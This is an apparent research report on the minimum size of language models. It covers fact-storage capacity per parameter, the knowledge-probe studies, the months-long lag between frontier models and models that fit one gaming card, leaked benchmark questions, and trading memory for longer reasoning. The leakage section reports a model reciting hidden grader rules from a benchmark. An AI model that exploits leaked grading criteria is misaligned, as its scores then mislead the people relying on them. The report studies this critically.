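Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. The researchers used the probabilities that the models assigned to the correct details to calculate how many bits the weights must have stored. The best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The figure hardly changed with the depth or design of the model. After training on questions about half the people, the models could also answer questions about the other half, so they had learned usable facts rather than just memorized sentences.

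Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training small models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the model has memorised the other 10. The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

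Morris and colleagues' figure covers everything the model memorised, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's covers only names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. Neither figure holds for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

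Extra precision adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained their models with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained models to 8 bits with no noticeable loss, but rounding them to 4 bits with a GPTQ-based program cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training. However a model is quantized, a weight can't store more information than it has bits, so a model with 1.125 bits per weight can't hold 2 bits of facts per parameter.

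### From 100 million people to a minimum size

Suppose a model has to know all the details in the table above for 100 million people. Leaving out the names, that is 47.6 bits per person, or 4.76 billion bits in total. A perfectly efficient file would take up about 0.6 GB. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 2.4 billion parameters.

| Model | Facts stored per parameter | Parameters needed | Size of the weights |
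|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 bits | 2.4 billion | 4.8 GB |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits | 2 bits | 2.4 billion | 2.4 GB |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 bits | 6.8 billion | 3.7 GB |
| 16-bit, each fact seen 100 times | 1 bit | 4.8 billion | 9.5 GB |

The 4-bit row uses Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per weight. In this example, the 4-bit model takes up more memory than the 8-bit one because it needs nearly three times as many parameters. This contradicts the usual advice for home users, but these models held as many facts as they could. Ordinary models lose much less at 4 bits. The 4-bit versions of Llama and Qwen that von Rad and colleagues tested kept almost all their knowledge, perhaps because those models had spare capacity or because the tests asked mainly about common facts.

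The limit also leaves room for a lot of knowledge in a small model. Based on word counts, Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits each. If they are right, the 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a 24 GB gaming card could store all of it even at 0.7 bits per parameter.

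Real models don't come close to that, and one reason is that most facts appear too rarely in training. A fact that appears 100 times takes up twice as much of the model as one that appears 1,000 times. Useless text also reduces capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was biographies that each appeared too rarely to be learned, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text, much as a web address labels a Wikipedia article, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

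### Testing released models on obscure facts

These experiments used small models and artificial text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, looks for the same limit in released models. Its 1,400 questions are split evenly into seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Harder ones require the founding date of a little-known university, or a computer scientist's research field and one piece of work connected with them.

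Six models of increasing size, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier is for questions that all six get wrong.

Li tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. The fit is good across the whole range, but a single model's score gives only a rough estimate of its size, with a 90 per cent error band of a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

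To look for progress over time, Li used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted:

score = constant + a × log₁₀(parameters) + b × months

If the densing law held for these questions, a new model would do as well as one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.045 to its score on Li's scale from 0 to 1, so scores at a fixed size would rise by about 0.0129 a month. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. This is far below the prediction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

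The interval doesn't rule out slow progress. At the top of the interval, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 1.8 a year. A tenfold reduction would then take nearly four years, compared with less than a year under the densing law.

A model's knowledge depends on its total size, which routing doesn't reduce. In the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, and active parameters only 41 per cent. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. But they agree that a model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of that size, not like one with 37 billion. In the biography experiments, a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per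 parameter as a model with 32 experts per layer, even though the latter used under 9 per cent of its parameters for each token.

### How far to trust the flat trend

Li wrote the first version in about four days, with AI agents doing much of the work and nobody reviewing it before publication. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the code raised the scores of small models in a way the paper said it didn't. It also found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share their names with others. Fixing these faults lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust the new figure either. Li accepted the criticism, and the revised version simplifies the scoring and drops 89 questions.

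The trend stayed flat when Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis with separate adjustments for each developer and each model family, without the models that defined the tiers, and with both scoring methods. The monthly change was within 0.004 of zero every time.

Refusals could have hidden some progress, because the revised test gives no points to a model that could answer correctly but declines to. But the first version deducted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, which favoured models that refused rather than guessed, and its trend was just as flat. A bigger weakness is that Benjamin and Lawrence used Li's questions, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with new ones.

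A flat trend also doesn't prove that models already hold as many facts as they can. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that a model of the same size could learn many more facts from cleaner or better-labelled training text. Developers may have had little reason to use training time on obscure facts, such as the founding dates of small universities. The counting argument sets a firm minimum size, but current models could be well above it.

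### Skills and facts

Li explains the result by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can make procedures and language more compact, but each fact still takes a certain number of bits to store. Scores on other tests broadly fit this explanation. The table gives the monthly change in score for open models, adjusted for model size.

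| Test | Models | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 30 | +0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | +0.03 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, and developers reported their own scores on every test except Li's, so tuning for well-known benchmarks may explain some of the gap. Phi-4 clearly shows the difference between reasoning and factual recall, since it beat its teacher on GPQA but did far worse on SimpleQA.

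The division between knowledge and skill isn't clean, however. Letting a model reason before it answers raised scores on Li's questions by 2.3 points on average, and by 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures to recall what the weights contain. Skills also include many facts. A programmer has to know the names of hundreds of library functions, and a doctor has to know which drugs interact.

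There seems to be no good measurement of how much expert work depends on facts too rare for a small model to store. Whether a model learns a fact depends more on how often training text states it than on how famous its subject is. Li found that models can often name a famous bridge but not give the year it opened, because most texts that mention the bridge leave out the year. By this standard, much of what professionals use every day is common, since textbooks, manuals and forums repeat it often. The fast gains on GPQA suggest that even difficult science questions need few rare facts. Work that draws on obscure case law, old equipment or unusual diseases probably needs many more.

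No comparable minimum is known for reasoning. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 entries, but a few lines of code can replace it. The shortest program for a task has a definite length, called the task's Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method can calculate it. Limited capacity may even encourage models to learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to do better on new text only once there was too much training text to memorise. One explanation is that a model that has run out of capacity has to store what its examples have in common. Reasoning must need some minimum number of parameters, but nobody can yet say whether current small models are close to it.

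### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to store a fact it can look up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Storage is cheap compared with graphics memory. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Searching it is much faster than streaming experts from a drive, because the program reads a few pages per question instead of gigabytes per token.

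Small models gain a great deal from retrieval. In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind connected a 7.5-billion-parameter model to a database of 2 trillion tokens, and it predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which is roughly 25 times larger. But at four bytes per token, that database would take up about 8 TB, more than most home computers can store. In 2022, Izacard and colleagues at Meta reported that Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model with retrieval, beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM by 3 points on a test of factual questions after training on only 64 examples. These models are old, but the principle still applies.

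Retrieval helps most with obscure facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the less popular subjects, models with retrieval beat far larger models without it. On popular subjects, large models did well unaided, and retrieval sometimes made their answers worse. For about a tenth of all questions, retrieval caused GPT-3 to give a wrong answer when it had answered correctly from memory, usually because the search had found the wrong passage.

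A search also needs a starting point. If a patient has an unusual combination of symptoms, a model with no stored facts about the disease behind them can't search for it by name, and a search for the symptoms may return only common illnesses. A model that stores those facts can connect the symptoms to the disease without searching. The same problem arises when a task depends on many facts at once, such as spotting that an idea from one field solves a problem in another. Searching several times and following up the results helps, but an agent still has to recognise what is relevant.

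Finally, retrieved text uses memory and time. Adding 5,000 tokens of documents to a prompt takes up about 0.66 GB of cache in Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. At the speeds Cai and colleagues measured on a phone, processing them would take between 3 and 43 seconds, depending on the software. That is a small burden for an occasional question, but it accumulates for an agent that has to look something up at every step.

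## How long frontier scores take to reach one gaming graphics card

The need to store facts limits how small a model can be, but it hasn't kept small models far behind on public tests. A model that fits on one gaming graphics card usually matches the best scores from 6 to 12 months earlier. This delay, called the consumer lag, was probably about 10 months in 2026. It is likely to be over a year on tests with secret questions, and longer for extended tasks than for single questions.

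### Epoch's estimate from August 2025

Epoch AI compared record scores over time for the best models of any kind, called the frontier, and for open models that fit on Nvidia's top gaming card of the time when stored with 4-bit weights. It set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted a straight line to each series of scores and calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

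| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes) | 12.4 months |

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models independently. Its index combines several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter lags are partly based on the same evidence.

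On LM Arena, the small models were a year behind the frontier but catching up, gaining about 125 points a year compared with the frontier's 80. If both trends continued, the small models would overtake the frontier in about two years. That is impossible, because a small model that beat all others would itself be the frontier. The trends therefore summarise past progress but are of little use for predicting future scores.

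The averages also hide large differences. These are some of the individual lags in Epoch's data for GPQA Diamond:

| Score to match | Frontier model | First single-card model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | GPT-4, June 2023 | Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 10 months |
| 42% | GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 13 months |
| 54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 6 months |
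| 60% | o1-mini, September 2024 | Qwen 32B distilled from R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| 75% | o1, December 2024 | None by August 2025 | Over 8 months |

The shortest lag followed a change of method at the frontier, when OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek soon used distillation to train an existing Qwen model to do the same. A larger card also shortened the lag, since by Epoch's limits the distilled model needs an RTX 5090. Two months later, LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B became the first model within the RTX 4090's limit to pass 60 per cent.

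One of several weaknesses Epoch lists is that its size limits assume a text of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise Epoch's allowance for the KV cache from 6.6 to 15 GiB. By the same calculation, a 24 GB card would have room for only about 11 billion parameters and a 32 GB card for about 25 billion. Answer length matters less for recent models such as Muse Glimmer, which have much smaller caches.

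Counting larger models that run with some weights in system memory would shorten the lag a little. On the other hand, published scores are normally for uncompressed models, while Epoch's limits assume 4-bit copies, which can perform slightly worse. Some scores came from the models' developers, and Epoch notes that these tend to be slightly higher than independent ones.

### Single-card models in 2026

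Single-card models have improved a lot since then, but few have independent scores that can be compared directly with frontier scores. The table shows some of the available evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 144.9 on Epoch's index | Epoch AI, independent |
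| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | Listed by Epoch in May without a score | Epoch AI, independent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | By July 2026 | 27 billion | 51.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Poolside, a rival developer |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 29.6 billion | Broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 | Meta, its developer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | By September 2026 | 27 billion | 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified | PrismML, which compresses it |
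| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 billion | Level with Qwen3.8-27B on the Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis, independent |

The Qwen3.5 score gives the clearest estimate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier had passed that score, 144.9, by April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 (147.3). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B arrived about 10 months later. The estimate is very uncertain because Epoch's range for the Qwen model is 141 to 151. A dense model might also have done better on the same card. In the next Qwen generation, the dense 27-billion-parameter model beat the 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts by 6 points on Terminal-Bench.

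In April 2026, Qwen3.6 Flash, which is probably the hosted version of that newer mixture-of-experts model, scored 145.2 on Epoch's index, hardly more than its predecessor. By then o3 was a year old. The lag therefore depends partly on when it is measured, since it grows until a better small model comes out.

If Muse Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, as Meta's claims suggest, it should score below that model's 155.1 on Epoch's index. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.3 in February 2026, so Muse Glimmer was probably more than six months behind the frontier when it came out in August.

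In programming, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, with a score of 80.9 per cent that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Qwen3.8-27B had also passed 80 per cent by September 2026, at most 10 months later. PrismML and Anthropic may have run the test differently, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between scores is not meaningful.

Inkling 2 Mini, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, needs less computation to reach this level of performance but does not exceed it. It passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, so it does the work of 48 layers without storing 48 separate sets of weights. Xataka's *Hay un modelo de IA local que está causando furor* reports that it uses a fifth as many active parameters per token as Qwen3.8-27B. It writes 38 per cent more tokens but needs 2.8 times less computation overall. It takes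 up about 20 GB, which suits a 32 GB card and can fit on a 24 GB one with some adjustments.

These results suggest a lag of 8 to 12 months on public tests. This estimate is rougher than Epoch's because it combines a few models and different tests instead of comparing two full series. It may also be out of date already, because Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026). Repeating the 2025 study with current models would give a firmer estimate.

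### Open-weight models that need a server

Many estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are shorter, but they cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the frontier's.

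The 10-month estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B compares scores in roughly the stricter way, so requiring a model to fit on one card added about four months in early 2026. The capability gap was also larger. Epoch found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Qwen model was about 12 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released a week earlier.

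The best open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open needs 1 TB of memory. It can run on four Mac Studio computers with 256 GB each, which together cost about $38,000.

The open-weight lag also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used one version of the Artificial Analysis index for all models. *How far behind are open models* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for hacking and a new test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

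| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Best of any size, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | Best of any size, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
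| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best of any size, September 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures all give the age of the matched frontier score, so they don't predict how long open models will take to match today's frontier. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 matched the 51-point index score of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model already had 60 points.

### Public and private tests

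Models with equal benchmark scores can still differ in capability. The best evidence is that open models lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models* set score thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. The lag was about four months longer on private tests.

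Developers of open models may tune them more heavily for well-known tests, or fail to remove test questions from the training data. But the lag measured on private tests may be too long. Private testers often use outside companies to host open models, to keep the questions from the developers, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions from FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, which may have made closed models look better.

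If single-card models lose as much on private tests as other open models do, their lag would be about 14 months instead of 10. That estimate is a guess, because the study measured the first open model to pass each threshold, and in recent years that model has usually been large. Epoch suspects that developers tune small models more heavily for benchmarks, so small models might lose more.

### Leaked test questions

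Sometimes a model's training data includes the actual test questions. Yiwei Qin, Muhang Xie and colleagues (2026) checked four open base models for this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
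|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval questions leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K questions leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, dropped from first place to last after the correction. One of its answers reproduced a spelling mistake from the original test. The correction is severe, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the method misses any questions that a model has seen but doesn't recite, so a result of 0 per cent doesn't prove that the training data contained no test questions.

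The results don't support dismissing all public scores, because two of the four models lost less than 2 points. The study didn't test any Qwen, Gemma or Muse model, so it doesn't show whether the leading single-card models have this problem.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn when a test leaks into their training data. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. The models had memorised the solutions without learning the maths, so they solved almost none of the problems when the researchers reworded them or changed the numbers.

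Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text weakened the effect. Developers train small models for home use on far more text per parameter than these experiments used, so a few stray copies of a test may do little to their scores. The models in the experiments were so small that they could solve almost no competition problems to begin with, so the results can't show whether leaked problems teach a stronger model something useful.

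Changing the questions also lowers the scores of much larger models. MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test, DeepSWE, and alters their requirements or starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder. The repeat included no closed models, so it doesn't show whether their scores would fall less.

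Kimi K3.1 Pro also seemed to reproduce some of the hidden rules that Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses to grade answers. It stated such rules during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions in a music task, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grader checks, although the task didn't mention them. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the numbers are approximate.

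Other tests show less sign of leakage. Zhang and colleagues checked whether 90 leading models did better on the 2025 AIME maths competition than their MATH-500 scores would predict. If questions had leaked, models released after the competition should have had an unusual advantage. Their advantage was small and could easily have been due to chance.

Leakage changes the measured lag between frontier and single-card models only if it raises one group's scores more than the other's. Results from fresh or private tests are therefore more useful here than any single example of a leak.

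### Knowledge and long tasks

The lag also varies with the kind of ability. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that developers could reach with a 13-billion-parameter model, which easily fits on a gaming card at 4 bits. By early 2026 the estimate was about 94 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, but only about 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro.

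The 52 per cent isn't reliable as an exact score. In Epoch's data, Phi-4, which has 15 billion parameters, scores 71 per cent on the same test, probably because the conditions differed. The contrast between the subjects is more useful, and it fits the evidence that small models have improved much faster at reasoning than at recalling facts. Epoch found similar lags for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but this is only weak evidence against that pattern, because neither test is mainly about obscure facts.

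Longer tasks seem to increase the lag too. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks, but only matched one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. A comment on *How far behind are open models* gives a similar example from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

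These results are for open-weight models that need servers. A single-card model could be further behind, since heavy compression and small size can both harm performance on long tasks. PrismML has shown its 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B making 180 tool calls offline while finding and fixing a software bug, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). This shows that a small model can complete a task of that length, but not how often it succeeds.

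The gap also depends on the software around a model. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that common comparisons test programming with a simple loop that lets the model run commands. Developers train models to work in fuller programs, such as Claude Code, so the gap in everyday use could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Everyday questions and office work

The short lag helps most with everyday questions, short programming jobs and maths. For these tasks, someone with a gaming card can expect results similar to those of the best models from about a year ago, and for many questions a newer model would do no better.

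*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Stanford researchers, measured the accuracy and power use of more than 20 local models on a million real single-turn chat and reasoning queries. Local models answered 88.7 per cent of the queries accurately, though the figure varied by subject. The share they could handle rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent in 2025.

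The 88.7 per cent figure appears to count a query as answered if any of the local models got it right. Someone at home would have to know in advance which model to use, so 71.3 per cent is probably closer to what one model can do. Even that may be high for a gaming card, because the study's limit of 20 billion active parameters allows mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b. At 4 bits, that model's weights alone take up about twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

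The study also measured accuracy per watt, which rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better chips for a factor of 1.7. This agrees with the memory evidence that most of the progress comes from the models.

People use AI for more than single questions. One reader of *How far behind are open models*, a programmer with access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, reported sometimes choosing Qwen, the smaller model. It needed close supervision, which helped the programmer keep understanding the code, but it still automated much of the boring work. That need for supervision would be a serious drawback for someone who wants to hand over a whole project.

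There is less evidence about office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets, and has professionals compare the results with human work. Its first edition tested only closed models, so it doesn't measure how far single-card models lag behind. Office work often combines long documents, specialist knowledge and many steps, so the lag is probably longer than on GPQA Diamond. Measuring the lag would require giving single-card models the same tasks, in the 4-bit form that people run, and having professionals grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

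## Small models that think longer: memory exchanged for time

Many of the small models that came close to the frontier did so by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer. A model that fits on a cheap card can match a larger one this way, though it needs more computation and usually takes longer to answer. Very small models gain little from long reasoning, and the growing KV cache uses up part of the memory saved.

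### How extra tokens make up for parameters

A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token. If it has to state the product of 27 and 14 immediately, it must do the whole calculation before writing the first digit. If it first writes that 27 × 10 is 270 and 27 × 4 is 108, each step is easy, and the last step can use the earlier results.

In Epoch AI's data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scores 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5 32B, which is more than twice as large but doesn't reason at length, scores 47. Some of the smaller model's gain probably reflects what it learned from R1, not just its longer answers.

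The other method is to sample many answers and choose one. Several attempts are much more likely than one to include a correct solution. If a program can check the answers, as with code that has tests, it can pick out a correct one. Without a checker, the most common answer is usually chosen, which is called majority voting. This works if the model is right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are all different, but it fails if the model also makes the same mistake 45 per cent of the time.

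A small model can also act as the judge, but reasoning for longer can make it less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions to GSM-Plus maths problems with 96.0 per cent accuracy when it had 10 tokens for its verdict, but 85.5 per cent when it had 8,192. With more tokens, it tended to follow plausible steps in the solution to a wrong conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose Qwen3-8B needs 18,000 tokens to solve a problem that Qwen3-32B solves in 2,000. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the 8B model writes nine 2,000-token answers at the same time. The memory figures come from *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) and are for 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache. The times are the shortest that the memory bandwidth of an RTX 5090 allows.

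| | 32B, 2,000 tokens | 8B, 18,000 tokens | 8B, nine answers of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 18.0 GiB | 5.7 GiB | 5.7 GiB |
| KV cache at the end | 0.5 GiB | 2.5 GiB | 2.5 GiB |
| Total memory | 18.5 GiB | 8.2 GiB | 8.2 GiB |
| Operations using the weights | 131 trillion | 295 trillion | 295 trillion |
| Shortest possible time | 22 s | 74 s | 8 s |

With long reasoning, the small model needs less than half the memory but more than twice the computation, and it takes over three times as long. Comparing each new token with all the earlier ones adds roughly another third to its computation.

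Nine short answers take much less time because the card reads the weights once for all nine, as a data centre does for nine users. This helps only if at least one short answer is right and there is a way to pick it out.

### Experiments that vary size and length together

In 2024, studies led by Snell, Wu and Brown examined how best to use a given amount of computation to answer a question. They counted arithmetic but not the time taken to read memory. By that measure, sampling a small model many times is often the way to get a high score with the least computation.

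*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the idea to training with a scaling law for dividing a total amount of computation between training a model and sampling it repeatedly. Under this law, the best model is much smaller than the usual training rule recommends and is trained on much more text. Developers who expect heavy use therefore have a reason to make small models even when memory is not limited.

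Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that the earlier method overestimates small models because it leaves out the time spent reading the KV cache. As models get smaller, the cache shrinks much less than the weights do. In the Qwen3 family, a model with twice as many parameters has a cache only 1.18 times as large. In the time a 14-billion-parameter model takes to generate 8,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model could generate 24,000 if only arithmetic counted, but only 9,000 when reading the cache takes most of the time.

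Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models benefited from reasoning for more than 10,000 tokens when all the resources used were counted. For smaller Qwen3 models, switching to a larger model was better. Among the Qwen models distilled from R1, the size threshold was 7 billion parameters.

These figures assume a data centre with many users. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that small models may be a better choice on local machines, where reading the weights can take most of the time. The method used in the table above supports this, since it implies that with 4-bit weights and one user, the 4-billion-parameter model could write about 20,000 tokens in the time the larger one takes to write 8,000.

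Kim and colleagues looked at memory instead. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in more than 1,700 combinations of size, precision, reasoning length, number of answers and cache compression. To make a model reason for longer, they replaced its end marker with the word "Wait".

They found a threshold at about 4.2 GiB of weights, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below it, memory was better spent on a larger model than on longer reasoning:

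| Better on AIME 2025 | Memory | Worse | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B at 8 bits, 6,000 tokens | 2.6 GiB | 0.6B at 8 bits, 18,000 tokens | 2.6 GiB |
| 4B at 4 bits, 10,000 tokens | 3.9 GiB | 1.7B at 8 bits, 18,000 tokens | 3.9 GiB |

The larger models were also faster, because they wrote fewer tokens. Above the threshold, longer reasoning was the better use of memory until accuracy levelled off. Majority voting was worthwhile only above the threshold. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is above it, as are the 27-billion-parameter models that people run on gaming cards, but many models for phones are below it.

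The best precision depended on the task. On GPQA Diamond, 4-bit weights were generally the best use of memory. On maths, the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat the 32-billion-parameter one at 4 bits while using less memory. This weakens the usual advice to run the largest model that fits at 4 bits, at least for long calculations. But the tests used only one quantization method, GPTQ, and AWQ or training with rounded weights might reduce accuracy less.

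### Problem size and answer length

Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested whether larger models solve harder problems and whether they need fewer tokens to do so (*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, September 2026). They gave five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four tasks of adjustable size: adding numbers, checking brackets, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and finding an item in a list. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens.

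The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

chance = floor + (starting chance − floor) × e^(−problem size / s)

The scale s measures how large a problem a model can handle. For addition, it was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If the starting chance were 100 per cent and the floor zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly 2 per cent of the time and the largest 76 per cent. Doubling a model's parameters multiplied s by only 1.61, so handling sums twice as long took about 2.7 times as many parameters.

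Larger models did not consistently give shorter correct answers, so a small model saved memory without writing more when it could solve the problem. It failed on larger problems despite having plenty of room for a longer answer, so longer reasoning did not make up for its size.

The tasks are simple and all the models come from one family. They also learned from the same teacher, which may be why their answers are similar in length. The length comparison leaves out failed attempts, though a small model spends time on those too.

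### Where longer reasoning stops helping

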